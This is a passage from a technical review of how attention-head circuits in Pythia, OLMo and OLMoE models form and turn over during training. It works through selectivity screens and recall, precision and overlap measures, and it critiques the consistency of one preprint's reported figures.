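A threshold set at the final checkpoint might be too high or too low for earlier ones. Xu checked this in Pythia 1B by measuring selectivity for a randomly chosen position instead of the true target, with 500 draws at each of five checkpoints.

| Training step | 99th percentile of random values | Highest random value | Highest induction selectivity | Heads above the 99th percentile |
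|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 7 | 125 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 256 | 178 | 33 |
| 20,000 | 2.08 | 74 | 192 | 33 |
| 80,000 | 1.45 | 768 | 152 | 43 |
| 143,000 | 1.98 | 482 | 182 | 33 |

The 99th percentile of the random values stays between 1.45 and 2.08, while the highest ranges from 7 to 768. Xu attributes the extremes to heads that concentrate on one position that a random draw happened to hit. At three of the five checkpoints, the highest random value exceeds the selectivity of the best induction head, so high selectivity alone doesn't prove that a head performs induction.

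Xu takes the steady 99th percentile to mean that the membership threshold needs no adjustment during training. The result supports only the narrower claim that a head must exceed about twice the baseline to stand out from noise at any of these checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, 33 heads do so, but only 3 pass the 50-times threshold. That higher threshold is based on the ablations, and Xu ran the sweep of thresholds only on finished models. No one has shown that a head with a selectivity of 40 matters as much at 6 billion tokens as at 300 billion.

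### Screening afresh or following the final heads backward

A researcher can apply the screen to every head at every checkpoint, or take the heads that pass at the last checkpoint and measure only those at earlier ones. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) takes the second approach with a head chosen from a finished model of 160 million parameters. The head gives 0.9 percent of its attention to the second mention of a repeated item at step 2,000, 85 percent at step 3,000 and 93 percent at the end of training. This is a good way to learn when a particular head began to perform its function, but it can't show which heads performed that function before.

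Write S(t) for the heads that pass at checkpoint t, and S(end) for those that pass at the last one. Following the final heads backward finds only the heads that are in both sets:

B(t) = S(t) ∩ S(end).

B(t) contains only heads from the final circuit by definition, so its precision is always 100 percent. The five-head example in the first section shows the consequence.

| Tokens seen | Screening every head | Following the final heads backward |
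|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1, 4 | 1 |
| 20 billion | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 60 billion | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 300 billion (end) | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

In the right-hand column, the circuit seems to have reached its final form by 20 billion tokens. Head 4, which later dropped out of the circuit, never appears in that column.

OLMoE has heads of this kind. Xu screened every head and found that the two strongest induction heads at the first public checkpoint had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Neither head is in the final circuit, so a researcher who followed that circuit back through the checkpoints would miss both.

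Screening again at every checkpoint also has a weakness, because a head whose selectivity drifts between 49 and 51 will join and leave the list without any real change in what it does. Xu therefore plots selectivity over time for every head that passes at any checkpoint, including those that drop out, so readers can see whether a head collapsed from 165 to 3 or only moved slightly around the threshold.

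### A signal that rises before a head passes

A head may start to specialise before it shows the induction pattern. To detect this, Xu measures how varied its output is. For each head at each checkpoint, the procedure collects the output at the second A for all 2,000 sequences and stacks these vectors into a matrix. A standard decomposition of the matrix gives its singular values σᵢ, which measure how strongly the outputs vary along different directions. The participation ratio is then

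PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ².

It works roughly as a count of the directions in use. If every output lies along one direction, the ratio is 1, and if the outputs spread equally over ten directions, it is 10. With 90 percent of the variation in one direction and 10 percent in another, it is about 1.4. (Other fields often use the same name for 1/Σ pᵢ², which behaves similarly.)

The strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B is L4·H4. Its participation ratio rises well before it passes the screen.

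| Tokens seen | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 21 billion | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

At 0.54 billion tokens the ratio is already about as high as at the end of training, but the head gives the induction target only a fifth of the baseline attention. Its output varies with the text, but it is not doing induction. Xu checked ten heads from the final circuits of the three billion-parameter models, and in all ten the ratio rose at or before the checkpoint where the head passed the screen. Xu chose these heads because they ended up as induction heads, so the result doesn't show how often a rising ratio leads to induction.

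A high ratio often marks a head that does something other than induction, or one that has learned nothing. Heads that copy the previous token or attend to their own position also produce varied output. In Pythia models, first-layer heads have a ratio of about 60 before training, because random attention mixes many tokens, and the ratio then falls during training. When Xu ranks heads by their ratio summed over training, only three of the eleven induction heads in Pythia 410M are in the top 30. Xu therefore describes the ratio as a general sign of specialisation and relies on the screen to identify the task.

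The ratio did pick out the right heads in a much smaller model. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters to retrieve a code word from earlier in a story. In one run, the ratio for four heads jumped from about 2 to more than 20 around the time the model learned the task. Removing those four heads from the trained model cut accuracy from 84 to 15 percent, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. Xu didn't need labels to find the heads, but did measure their output at the position where the model has to recall the word, which requires some knowledge of the task.

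### Progress measures and the local learning coefficient

Researchers had earlier ways to detect a mechanism before it shows in behaviour. The best-known come from grokking, in which a small network fits its training data quickly but starts to handle new examples only after much more training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied networks that learn modular addition, the kind of sum used on a clock face. The finished network represents numbers as waves and needs only a few "key" frequencies to compute the answer. This gave them two measures for earlier checkpoints:

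- Restricted loss is the error when they keep only the key frequencies. It falls once the general method begins to work.
- Excluded loss is the error on the training data when they remove only the key frequencies. It shows how well the network does from memorised answers.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applies both measures to a broader family of operations. Excluded loss falls as the network memorises its examples, then rises as the general circuit forms. Restricted loss starts to fall by the end of that period, but performance on new examples improves only later, as the network removes what it had memorised. The general circuit can be in place before the network can do the task. In the invented five-head example the order was reversed, so either can come first.

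Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Like following the final heads backward, this can miss mechanisms the network used only temporarily. Restricted loss, for example, would not reveal any frequencies that a network had relied on for a while and later dropped.

A newer version avoids the problem by using a task whose rule is known from the start. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the right answers form a checkerboard on a 48-by-48 grid, so researchers don't need the final network to separate out the part of the output that follows the rule. The induction screen has a similar advantage, because its target follows from the definition of induction. But both methods require knowing the right pattern in advance, and few language tasks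 have a rule this simple.

The local learning coefficient requires no such pattern. It measures the complexity of what a model has learned from the shape of the loss around its current weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

For small ε, the volume of the region of weights where the loss is within ε of its minimum is proportional to ε^λ (apart from a possible logarithmic factor), and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. For a model with two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ can take any value and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. The coefficient is lower when fewer weights have to be set precisely.

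*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adapts the measure to single heads. The curves of different heads start out alike and separate as the heads specialise. At the end of training, heads that follow a simple algorithm, such as induction, have lower values than heads that memorise common word sequences. The measure can therefore help date when a head starts to differ from the others, but a low value does not prove that a head performs induction, since heads that match brackets also have low values. The theory also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is generally not true in the middle of training.

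### What wide gaps between checkpoints hide

All these methods can narrow down the time of a change only to the interval between two checkpoints. Xu examined ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B and eight of OLMoE, with longer intervals later in training.

| Change | Last checkpoint before it | First checkpoint where it is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of L4·H4 rises (Pythia 1B) | 0.13 billion tokens | 0.54 billion tokens |
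| L4·H4 passes the induction screen (Pythia 1B) | 1.07 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Sinks grow from 7 to 70 percent of heads (OLMo 1B) | 117 billion | 264 billion |
| First induction heads appear (OLMoE) | none available | 20 billion |

Xu reports that L4·H4 passed the screen at about 12 times the token count at which its participation ratio rose. Because of the gaps between checkpoints, the true factor could be anywhere from 2 to 47. Xu also calls the growth of sinks in OLMo a sharp transition, but the growth could have been spread gradually over 147 billion tokens, about half of Pythia's training run.

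Gaps between checkpoints can make a circuit appear to form later than it did. In Xu's main series of ten checkpoints for Pythia 1B, a head first passes the 50-times threshold for induction selectivity at 6.3 billion tokens. Xu's noise calibration includes a checkpoint that the main series omits, step 1,000, at 2.1 billion tokens. The highest selectivity there is 125, so at least one head had already passed the threshold. The formation circuit consists of the heads that pass at the first checkpoint where any head does. Xu takes it from 6.3 billion tokens, but a different set of heads may have passed at 2.1 billion.

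The gaps between checkpoints are widest late in training, which makes it hard to tell whether membership is stable there. The last two checkpoints are at 80 and 300 billion tokens for Pythia, 1,350 and 3,048 billion for OLMo, and 3,355 and 5,117 billion for OLMoE. A head could pass the screen and then lose the pattern within one of these gaps without appearing on a list. Researchers could check this at least for Pythia, because 104 public checkpoints lie between the last two that Xu used.

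## Recall of the final circuit, and what it cannot show

Xu reports that in three models the selectivity screen picked out two thirds of the final induction circuit's heads within the first 0.3 to 2 percent of training. This figure counts only the final heads that had already appeared, so it would be the same whether no other heads passed the screen at that checkpoint or fifty did. It therefore cannot show that most of the circuit had settled by then.

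### Recall, precision and overlap

Write C_t for the circuit that a researcher finds at checkpoint t, and C_T for the final circuit. (For the selectivity screen, these are the sets S(t) and S(end) from the previous section.) With vertical bars for the number of components in a set, there are three ways to compare the two circuits:

recall = |C_t ∩ C_T| / |C_T|

precision = |C_t ∩ C_T| / |C_t|

Jaccard overlap = |C_t ∩ C_T| / |C_t ∪ C_T|

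Recall is low when the early list lacks heads that are in the final circuit, and precision is low when it contains heads that are not. Either error lowers the Jaccard overlap J, which can be computed from recall and precision: 1/J = 1/recall + 1/precision − 1.

Recall is easy to maximize on its own. A list of all 128 attention heads in Pythia 1B has 100 percent recall for any circuit of heads, but if the final circuit has three heads, the list's precision is only 2.3 percent.

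The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the subject-verb agreement neurons that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia 1B. All 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000 also belong to the 42-neuron circuit at step 8,000, and 20 of them belong to the 41-neuron circuit at step 50,000. If training had ended at the later checkpoint in each pair, recall of the final circuit would be 100% at step 8,000 in the first pair and about 49% at step 18,000 in the second.

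| Early circuit | Circuit treated as final | Shared neurons | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 8,000 (42 neurons) | step 18,000 (21 neurons) | 21 | 100% | 50% |
| step 18,000 (21 neurons) | step 50,000 (41 neurons) | 20 | 49% | 95% |

A researcher looking only at recall would think the circuit in the first row was finished at step 8,000, although half of its neurons were about to drop out. She would think the circuit in the second row was half built, although nearly every neuron in it would stay. At the real end of training, 18 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 are still in the circuit, a precision of 86 percent. Calculating recall would also require knowing how many neurons joined later.

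### Xu's recall figures

For each of three models, Xu gives the number of training tokens at which the screen had found a third, two thirds and all of the final induction heads. The shares of training in brackets are these token counts divided by the total length of each run.

| Model | Heads in final circuit | One third found | Two thirds found | All found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 0.5 billion (0.2%) | 6 billion (2%) | 80 billion (27%) |
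| OLMo 1B | 3 | 2 billion (0.07%) | 10 billion (0.3%) | 3,048 billion (100%) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 20 billion (0.4%) | 41 billion (0.8%) | 1,677 billion (33%) |

These results come from a single-author preprint with one training run per model, so they describe three particular runs.

Shares of training are hard to compare between models. Pythia reaches two thirds after the fewest tokens but the largest share of training, because its run was a tenth as long as OLMo's. OLMoE appears to need the most tokens, but that may only be because its public checkpoints begin so late.

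Going from two thirds to all of the final heads takes much longer, about 13 times as many tokens in Pythia, 40 times in OLMoE and 300 times in OLMo. Xu explains that the remaining heads often hover near the selectivity threshold of 50 before they pass, and describes the two thirds found early as the "core" of the circuit. That may be right, but recall can't distinguish a core from any other two thirds because it gives every final head the same weight. The strongest final head in Pythia, L4·H4, does pass by 6 billion tokens, which gives the description some support in that model.

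### Five heads in Pythia at 6 billion tokens

The recall table doesn't give precision at this checkpoint, but we can calculate it for Pythia from other figures in the same preprint. The final circuit consists of L4·H4, L7·H0 and L7·H1. A recall of two thirds means that two of these heads, L4·H4 and one of the layer 7 heads, pass at 6 billion tokens. Xu also reports that at least five heads pass at that checkpoint, and that the Jaccard overlap between the formation circuit and the final circuit is 0.33.

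If n heads pass at 6 billion tokens and two of them are in the three-head final circuit, the two circuits together contain n + 3 − 2 = n + 1 different heads. The overlap is 2/(n + 1), which rounds to 0.33 only when n is 5. So five heads pass, and three of them are missing from the final circuit. This matches Xu's separate observation that three early induction heads in Pythia later lost the pattern and became attention sinks.

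| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2 of the 3 final heads | 67% |
| Precision | 2 of the 5 early heads | 40% |
| Jaccard overlap | 2 of 6 different heads | 0.33 |

The early list is still far better than chance. Someone who picked five of Pythia's 128 heads at random would get at least two of the three final heads about once in 275 tries. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu calls the method "predictive" because it recovers most of the final circuit from an early checkpoint. But a forecast should also be judged by the heads it names wrongly, and three of the five named heads dropped out. The list also missed one of the final heads.

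### Where the counts disagree

The same arithmetic doesn't reproduce the reported overlap for OLMo. According to the recall table, two of its three final heads pass at 10 billion tokens. Xu's separate count of passing heads first reaches three at 23 billion, so no other head can pass at 10 billion. The overlap with the final circuit should therefore be 0.67, but Xu reports 0.33.

The reported figure would fit the checkpoint at 2 billion tokens if exactly one head passes there and that head is in the final circuit. Precision would then be 100 percent, and the overlap would be low only because two heads had not yet joined the circuit. OLMo would then differ from Pythia, where the overlap is low mostly because early heads dropped out of the circuit. Xu's summary gives both causes for all three models together.

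In OLMo, at least three heads pass the screen at 23 billion tokens, but the screen doesn't find all three final heads until the end of training. At least one of the heads that pass at 23 billion must therefore drop out later. Yet Xu reports no clean case of an OLMo induction head losing the pattern. These can both be true if the head fell from just above the threshold to just below it.

For OLMoE, recalls of 33 and 67 percent are impossible, because a circuit of four heads allows only multiples of 25 percent. The table may instead give the first checkpoint with at least that recall. On this reading, two of the four final heads pass at 20 billion tokens and three pass at 41 billion. The reported overlap of 0.29 supports the first count, since the overlap would be 2/7 if five heads pass at 20 billion tokens and two of them are final heads. But Xu's text says that two of the four heads pass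 at 41 billion tokens, a recall of only 50 percent. If the text is right, the claim of two-thirds recall within 2 percent of training holds for two of the models but is unsupported for OLMoE.

Pythia's earliest entry is also doubtful. A recall of one third at 0.5 billion tokens requires one head from the final circuit to pass at that point, but Xu dates the circuit's formation to about 6 billion tokens. L4·H4 can't be that head, because only its participation ratio had risen by then. The entry may count that rise by mistake.

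None of this affects the Pythia count at 6 billion tokens, where the recall, the number of passing heads, the overlap and the number of heads that later left the circuit are consistent with each other. The OLMo and OLMoE figures need checking against the underlying data before anyone relies on them for an exact date.

### From full recall to stable membership

Suppose that a researcher finds every final head at some checkpoint t and concludes that the circuit has had stable membership since then. Her conclusion depends on five premises:

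1. The final list is the right list of heads for the finished model.
2. Every head on the final list passes the screen at t.
3. No other head passes at t.
4. Between t and the end of training, no head leaves and returns, and no other head joins for a time.
5. A head that passes the screen does causal work in the circuit.

Full recall shows only that every final head passes at t, meaning that C_T is contained in C_t. If no other head passes, the two sets are equal, but that compares only two checkpoints. The list is stable only if it also stays the same at every checkpoint in between. Even a stable list describes a stable circuit only if the right heads are on it and passing the screen reflects what they do.

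Two invented histories show how little recall constrains the rest. In both, the final circuit consists of heads 1, 2 and 3.

| Tokens seen | Recall in both histories | Heads that pass in history A | Heads that pass in history B | Precision in history B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 33% | 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 25% |
| 20 billion | 67% | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 50% |
| 80 billion | 100% | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 60% |
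| 150 billion | 100% | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 60% |
| 300 billion (end) | 100% | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 100% |

In history A, heads join and never leave, and membership is stable from 80 billion tokens on. In history B, five heads pass for a while and then drop out, and membership keeps changing until the end. Recall rises even while head 3 leaves and comes back, because heads 1 and 2 join in the meantime.

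Precision separates the two histories, but neither precision nor recall can detect one temporary head replacing another. Between 80 and 150 billion tokens in history B, head 4 leaves and head 8 joins, yet recall stays at 100 percent and precision at 60 percent because both measures compare each list with the final circuit. A researcher can detect the replacement only by comparing the lists from successive checkpoints.

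Counting heads has a similar weakness, because a circuit can keep the same number of heads while the heads themselves change. Xu calls the induction circuit "essentially complete by 20B tokens" because the number of passing heads has reached its final range by about then. OLMo has at least three passing heads at 23 billion tokens and three at the end, but if the recall table is right, they aren't the same three.

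### How well the other premises hold

An error in the final list matters a great deal when the list has only three heads. The third head in OLMo's final circuit barely passes the screen, and in the companion paper Xu concludes that the other two carry the model's full induction capability. If those two are the ones that pass at 10 billion tokens, then without the third head the screen would find the whole final circuit after 0.3 percent of training instead of 100 percent.

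In Pythia, the choice of list could raise or lower recall. If the full circuit has six heads, as Xu suggests, the two final heads found at 6 billion tokens make up a third of it instead of two thirds. Recall would be higher than a third if the six include any of the other three early heads.

The premise that no head outside the final circuit passes is false for Pythia at 6 billion tokens, where three such heads pass. Recall is full at 80 billion tokens, but the recall table doesn't show whether those extra heads still pass then. The list at 80 billion could therefore contain only the three final heads, or others as well.

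There is also little evidence about whether heads leave the circuit and return. The recall table gives only the first checkpoint at which the screen finds each share of the final circuit. A head in the final circuit could later drop below the threshold and rise above it again without changing the table. In Pythia, the next checkpoint in the series after 80 billion tokens is the last one, where recall has to be 100 percent. Xu mentions that membership shifts by one head across late checkpoints, and so doesn't treat full recall as the end of the process.

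The screen measures attention, so recall depends on the assumption that a head with the induction pattern contributes to induction. The screen can also miss heads that contribute, since some heads in OLMoE still do so after they lose the pattern. The list of heads it selects could therefore change while the causal circuit stays the same, or the reverse.

### Recall depends on where training ends

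At the final checkpoint, C_t and C_T are the same set, so recall is 100 percent whatever the model has learned. Even three heads drawn at random from the finished model would have full recall there. OLMo first reaches full recall at 3,048 billion tokens, the last checkpoint of the run. This shows only that at each earlier checkpoint in the series, including the one at 1,350 billion tokens, at least one final head failed the screen, which is evidence against an early finish. Xu remarks that two of the three models reach full recall only at or near the final checkpoint, but according to the table this is true only of OLMo. Pythia and OLMoE reach it with about 70 percent of training left.

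Nobody can calculate recall during training, because the formula contains C_T. At 6 billion tokens, a researcher studying Pythia would have had five heads that passed the screen, but she could not have used recall to tell which would last. Even if she had known that exactly two would, she would have had ten possible pairs to choose from. Xu writes that identifying the circuit does not require the final model. The screen can run on any checkpoint, but showing that it has found two thirds of the final circuit requires the finished model for comparison.

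Recall also depends on when the developers stopped training. If Pythia's training had ended at 6 billion tokens, all five heads would have formed the final circuit, including the three that later became sinks, and recall at that checkpoint would have been 100 percent instead of 67. Longer training could also remove heads that now count as final, which would change the recall of every earlier checkpoint even though the weights saved there stayed the same.

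Recall also moves in large steps because there are so few heads. One head accounts for 33 percentage points in Pythia and OLMo, and for 25 in OLMoE. In Pythia or OLMo, recall can go from 67 to 100 percent when a single head crosses the threshold. Another training run might produce a different number of final heads, which would change the size of each step. For these models, listing the heads and their selectivities is more informative than giving a percentage.

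### A cheap list of candidates

Early recall is still useful for deciding which heads to test. Removing each pair of heads from Pythia 1B would take 8,128 experiments. Only five heads pass at 6 billion tokens, and a researcher can remove every combination of them, from single heads to all five, in 31 experiments. She can then find out which of the five matter at that checkpoint and whether some act as backups for others.

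She can make the list longer if missing a head would be worse than testing some that don't matter. In the companion paper, Xu recommends a selectivity threshold of 2 for this and keeps the threshold of 50 for claims about membership. The lower threshold leaves about 21 to 38 percent of a model's heads to examine. Any head with a selectivity of at least 10 also exceeds 2, so Xu's observation that the lower threshold captures all such heads doesn't show that the longer list contains every head that matters. For example, a duplicate-token head that never attends to the induction target can fail even the threshold of 2.

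Xu goes further and suggests that about one percent of the planned training would be enough for a researcher who only wants to identify the circuit. Whether it is enough depends on which model she wants to explain. If she stops training there, she can study how that model performs induction, since the heads she identified belong to it. If she wants to explain the finished model, she will spend part of her time on heads that have since left the circuit and may miss some that joined later. Running the screen again on the finished model would correct both mistakes with little extra work.

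## Whether the membership of a circuit is stable

Few circuits reach a fixed set of components, so researchers usually measure how much the component lists from different checkpoints overlap. The result depends on which checkpoints they compare and how they count components that join or leave.

### Measures of stability

Write J(A, B) for the Jaccard overlap of two circuits. With C_t and C_T as before, there are four common ways to measure stability:

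- Overlap with the final circuit is J(C_t, C_T).
- Overlap between adjacent checkpoints is J(C_t, C_(t−1)).
- The smoothed average of Tigges and colleagues is x̂(t) = 0.5 · x̂(t − 1) + 0.5 · x(t), where x(t) is the overlap between the current circuit and earlier ones.
- The settling point is the earliest checkpoint τ for which C_t = C_T at every t ≥ τ.

In an invented example of what the first two can miss, a circuit has ten heads at each of eleven checkpoints, and a new head replaces one of the original ten in every interval.

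| Checkpoint | Overlap with previous checkpoint | Overlap with final circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none available | 0 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 (last) | 0.82 | 1 |

The overlap between adjacent checkpoints stays high, even though none of the original heads are left by the end. This overlap also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. A researcher who had only checkpoints 0, 5 and 10 would measure an overlap of 0.33 instead of 0.82. The overlap with the final circuit rises to 1, even though heads are leaving as fast at the end as at the start, so a rising curve doesn't show that a circuit is becoming more stable.

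The smoothed average makes long-term trends easier to see but blurs sudden changes. Tigges and colleagues compare each circuit with all earlier ones and don't explain how they combine the comparisons into x(t). If x(t) uses only the previous checkpoint, a circuit that replaces half its heads in one step has values of 1, 0.33, 1 and 1. The smoothed values are 1, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.92. Two checkpoints after the change, the curve is almost back to 1, even though the circuit hasn't regained its old heads.

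The settling point is the only one of the four measures that tests directly for stable membership, but it is very strict, because one weak head that crosses the threshold late in training moves the settling point to the end of the run. Membership also can't settle before every head in the final circuit has appeared, so Xu's recall figures give a lower limit on the induction circuit's settling point: 80 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 1,677 billion in OLMoE and the end of training in OLMo.

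None of the four measures separates heads that join from heads that leave. For that, a researcher also needs retention, the share of an earlier circuit's components that are still in a later one:

retention = |C_s ∩ C_t| / |C_s|, for an earlier checkpoint s and a later checkpoint t.

When the later circuit is the final one, retention is the same number as the precision defined in the previous section.

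### Head replacement in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues conducted the first broad study of circuit membership over a long training run. Earlier work had followed models for at most about 50 million tokens, and the components in those models seemed to stay the same once formed. Pythia's training run is 6,000 times as long, and heads often lost their roles during it.

The clearest examples of heads changing roles come from Pythia-160m. Head (4,6), which is head 6 in layer 4, became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main successor head, (5,9), lost its role while head (11,0) became a stronger successor head. Performance on the tasks stayed level. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the model may self-repair, with other components making up for a lost one, but they did not test this.

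A head can also change its role without leaving the circuit. In their diagram of the finished model's IOI circuit, (4,6) appears again, now as an induction head. Membership lists from 10 billion tokens and from the final checkpoint would both include it, but comparing them would not show that its role had changed.

To study whole circuits rather than single heads, Tigges and colleagues computed the smoothed average for five sizes of Pythia on four tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a year so that a war ends after it starts. Larger models had higher averages and fewer sharp drops, and the models with 70 and 160 million parameters were the most volatile. On the pronoun task, circuits changed substantially even late in training.

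Larger models may show higher overlap partly because their circuits contain more components, so each replacement lowers the overlap less. Replacing one component out of 20 gives an overlap of 0.90, while replacing one out of 100 gives 0.98. A fairer comparison would use the share of components that leave per billion tokens, which doesn't depend on circuit size in this way.

The overlap can also fall when a circuit changes size, even if none of its components are replaced. The number of components a circuit needs to pass the 80 percent test sometimes fluctuates a great deal between checkpoints. If a circuit grows from 40 components to 80 and keeps all the original ones, the overlap is 0.5.

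Tigges and colleagues also compared each circuit with the final one. Components entered and left the circuit at every checkpoint, while the overlap with the final circuit tended to rise. They interpret the rise as the model slowly drifting towards its final circuit. That may be true, but steady replacement would also produce a rise, as in the ten-head example. When they compared weighted edges instead of components, the overlap curve was smoother and stayed high at the end. This would make sense if many of the components that entered and left were weak ones near the cutoff.

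Yao and colleagues found a similar change among the heads responsible for subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B. Early in training, L15·H7 and L15·H2 accounted for almost all of the heads' contribution. By step 18,000, or about 38 billion tokens, L13·H7 had become the most important head, and it stayed the most important until training ended. L15·H2 continued to contribute, but less. Yao and colleagues ranked heads by causal tests of necessity and sufficiency, so this result doesn't depend on recognising a particular attention pattern.

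### Turnover in the induction circuit

The table gives the Jaccard overlaps that Xu reports between the formation circuit and the final circuit in three models. The other figures follow from these overlaps, the sizes of the final circuits, and Xu's remarks about which heads joined or left.

| Model | Heads at formation | Kept to the end | Lost | Gained | Overlap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
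| Pythia 1B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 100% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 | 40% |

Xu notes that Pythia and OLMo have the same overlap for opposite reasons. Pythia lost most of its early heads, while OLMo kept its single early head and added two more. Only the retention figures distinguish the two cases.

For several heads, Xu gives the selectivity at formation and at the end of training.

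| Head | Model | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| L7·H15 | OLMoE | 165 | 3 |
| L6·H1 | OLMoE | 156 | 1 |
| L10·H2 | OLMoE | 59 | 20 |
| L5·H7 | Pythia | 164 | about 50 |
| L9·H8 | OLMoE | 25 | 165 |
| L12·H8 | OLMo | 1 | 56 |

Some of the heads that dropped out had been among the strongest. L7·H15 and L6·H1 were OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at formation, and in Pythia, L5·H7 was nearly as selective as the leading head, L4·H4 (172). A researcher who kept only the strongest heads from an early OLMoE checkpoint would therefore have kept heads that later dropped out.

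Xu's count of attention sinks grows between formation and the end of training, from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. No head that became a sink stopped being one at any threshold Xu tried, so retention is 100 percent in all three models. The Jaccard overlaps are only 0.11, 0.05 and 0.02 because the final sets are much larger than the early ones. Judged by overlap alone, sinks would seem far less stable than induction heads, although they are the only class that never lost a member in any of the three models.

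Membership can also change much more than the number of heads does. OLMoE had 37 heads that attended to their own position at formation and 44 at the end, but only 15 heads were in both sets. Of the original heads, 22 dropped out, and 29 new ones joined, so retention is 41 percent and the overlap is 0.23.

Xu concludes that heads that do specialised computation turn over, but sinks do not. The evidence for turnover in specialised heads is uneven. In OLMoE, the induction, previous-token and self-attending heads all turn over. In the two dense models, which have no experts, only Pythia's induction circuit clearly replaces its heads. OLMo's induction circuit loses none of its formation heads, and few previous-token or self-attending heads drop out in either model.

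Xu also writes that the circuit's identity becomes fixed only late in training. A comparison between formation and the final checkpoint shows that the heads changed, but not whether or when they stopped changing.

### Changing roles in OLMo-7B

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo-7B recalls facts such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They used 160 facts, 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, and the finished model, trained on 2,731 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they used a method called information flow routes to trace every predicted token back through the model, keeping the components whose contributions exceeded a threshold. The method needs little enough compute to run on a 7-billion-parameter model, but it measures how much a component contributes to the residual stream and does not test what happens when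 the component is removed.

They then gave each of the model's 1,024 attention heads the broadest role it qualified for. A general head is active in more than 10 percent of cases across all the tokens in the sentences. An entity head is active that often only for the subject and answer tokens. A relation-answer head is active that often only for the answers of one relation, such as capital cities, and an answer-specific head only for the answer to a single fact. All other heads count as inactive.

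The number of active heads rose from 113 (11 percent of all heads) to 423 (41 percent). This growth limits how much the earliest sets can overlap with the final ones, even if no head ever drops out of the set.

| Role | Heads at the start | Heads at the end | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 0.40 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 | 0.10 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 | 0.11 |
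| All active heads | 113 | 423 | 0.27 |

Hakimi and colleagues describe general heads as highly consistent with the final model throughout training. However, at the start of training, the overlap between these heads and the final set can't have been more than 0.40. The description therefore either fits later checkpoints better or refers to retention, which has no such limit.

Answer-specific heads changed the most. Their overlap with the final model was only 0.2 even at the last checkpoint before it, so if the two sets were about the same size, they shared about a third of their heads. That checkpoint is at 838 billion tokens and the finished model is at 2,731 billion, a gap that covers 69 percent of training. Many heads changed roles during that gap, but they could have done so soon after 838 billion tokens and then stayed the same.

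Many of these heads may also have remained active. Each head is given only the broadest role it qualifies for, so an answer-specific head that starts to contribute to more facts becomes a relation-answer or general head and leaves the answer-specific set. Hakimi and colleagues find that specialised heads tend to move towards more general roles, although some become inactive. The overlap for one role can therefore be 0.2 while the overlap for all active heads is much higher.

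MLP blocks were far steadier, and from the middle layers on they almost never changed roles. Hakimi and colleagues give two reasons for caution. They used an activation threshold of 90 percent for MLP blocks instead of 10, and each block contains so many neurons that it is likely to look general whatever its individual neurons do. The model also has only 32 blocks, all of them active, so the set of active blocks can't change. The neurons involved within a block can still change, as the agreement neurons in Pythia 1B did.

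*Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) compares the top 1 percent of neurons in the attention heads of a dense OLMo model and a mixture-of-experts model. In the mixture-of-experts model, the overlap between training stages reached 0.45 at step 100,000, fell to 0.33 at 200,000 and climbed to 0.58 by 1,200,000. In OLMo, it peaked at 0.25 and fell to 0.15 by step 600,000. Two random selections of 1 percent would overlap by 0.005, so both models kept far more neurons than expected by chance. The dense model was less stable here, whereas Xu found the broadest turnover in a mixture-of-experts model. The two studies measure different units in different ways, and each compares very few models, so neither supports a general rule about which design is more stable.

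### What an overlap of one third means

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of only 0.33 still share half their heads. If the circuits differ in size, the overlap can't reach 1. The highest possible value is 0.6 for Pythia's circuits of five and three heads, and 0.8 for OLMoE's circuits of five and four. OLMo's formation circuit has one head and its final circuit has three, so its overlap of 0.33 is the highest possible.

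The overlap is also well above chance. Suppose someone drew five of Pythia's 128 heads at random and then independently drew three.

| Heads in common | Jaccard overlap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 11.0% |
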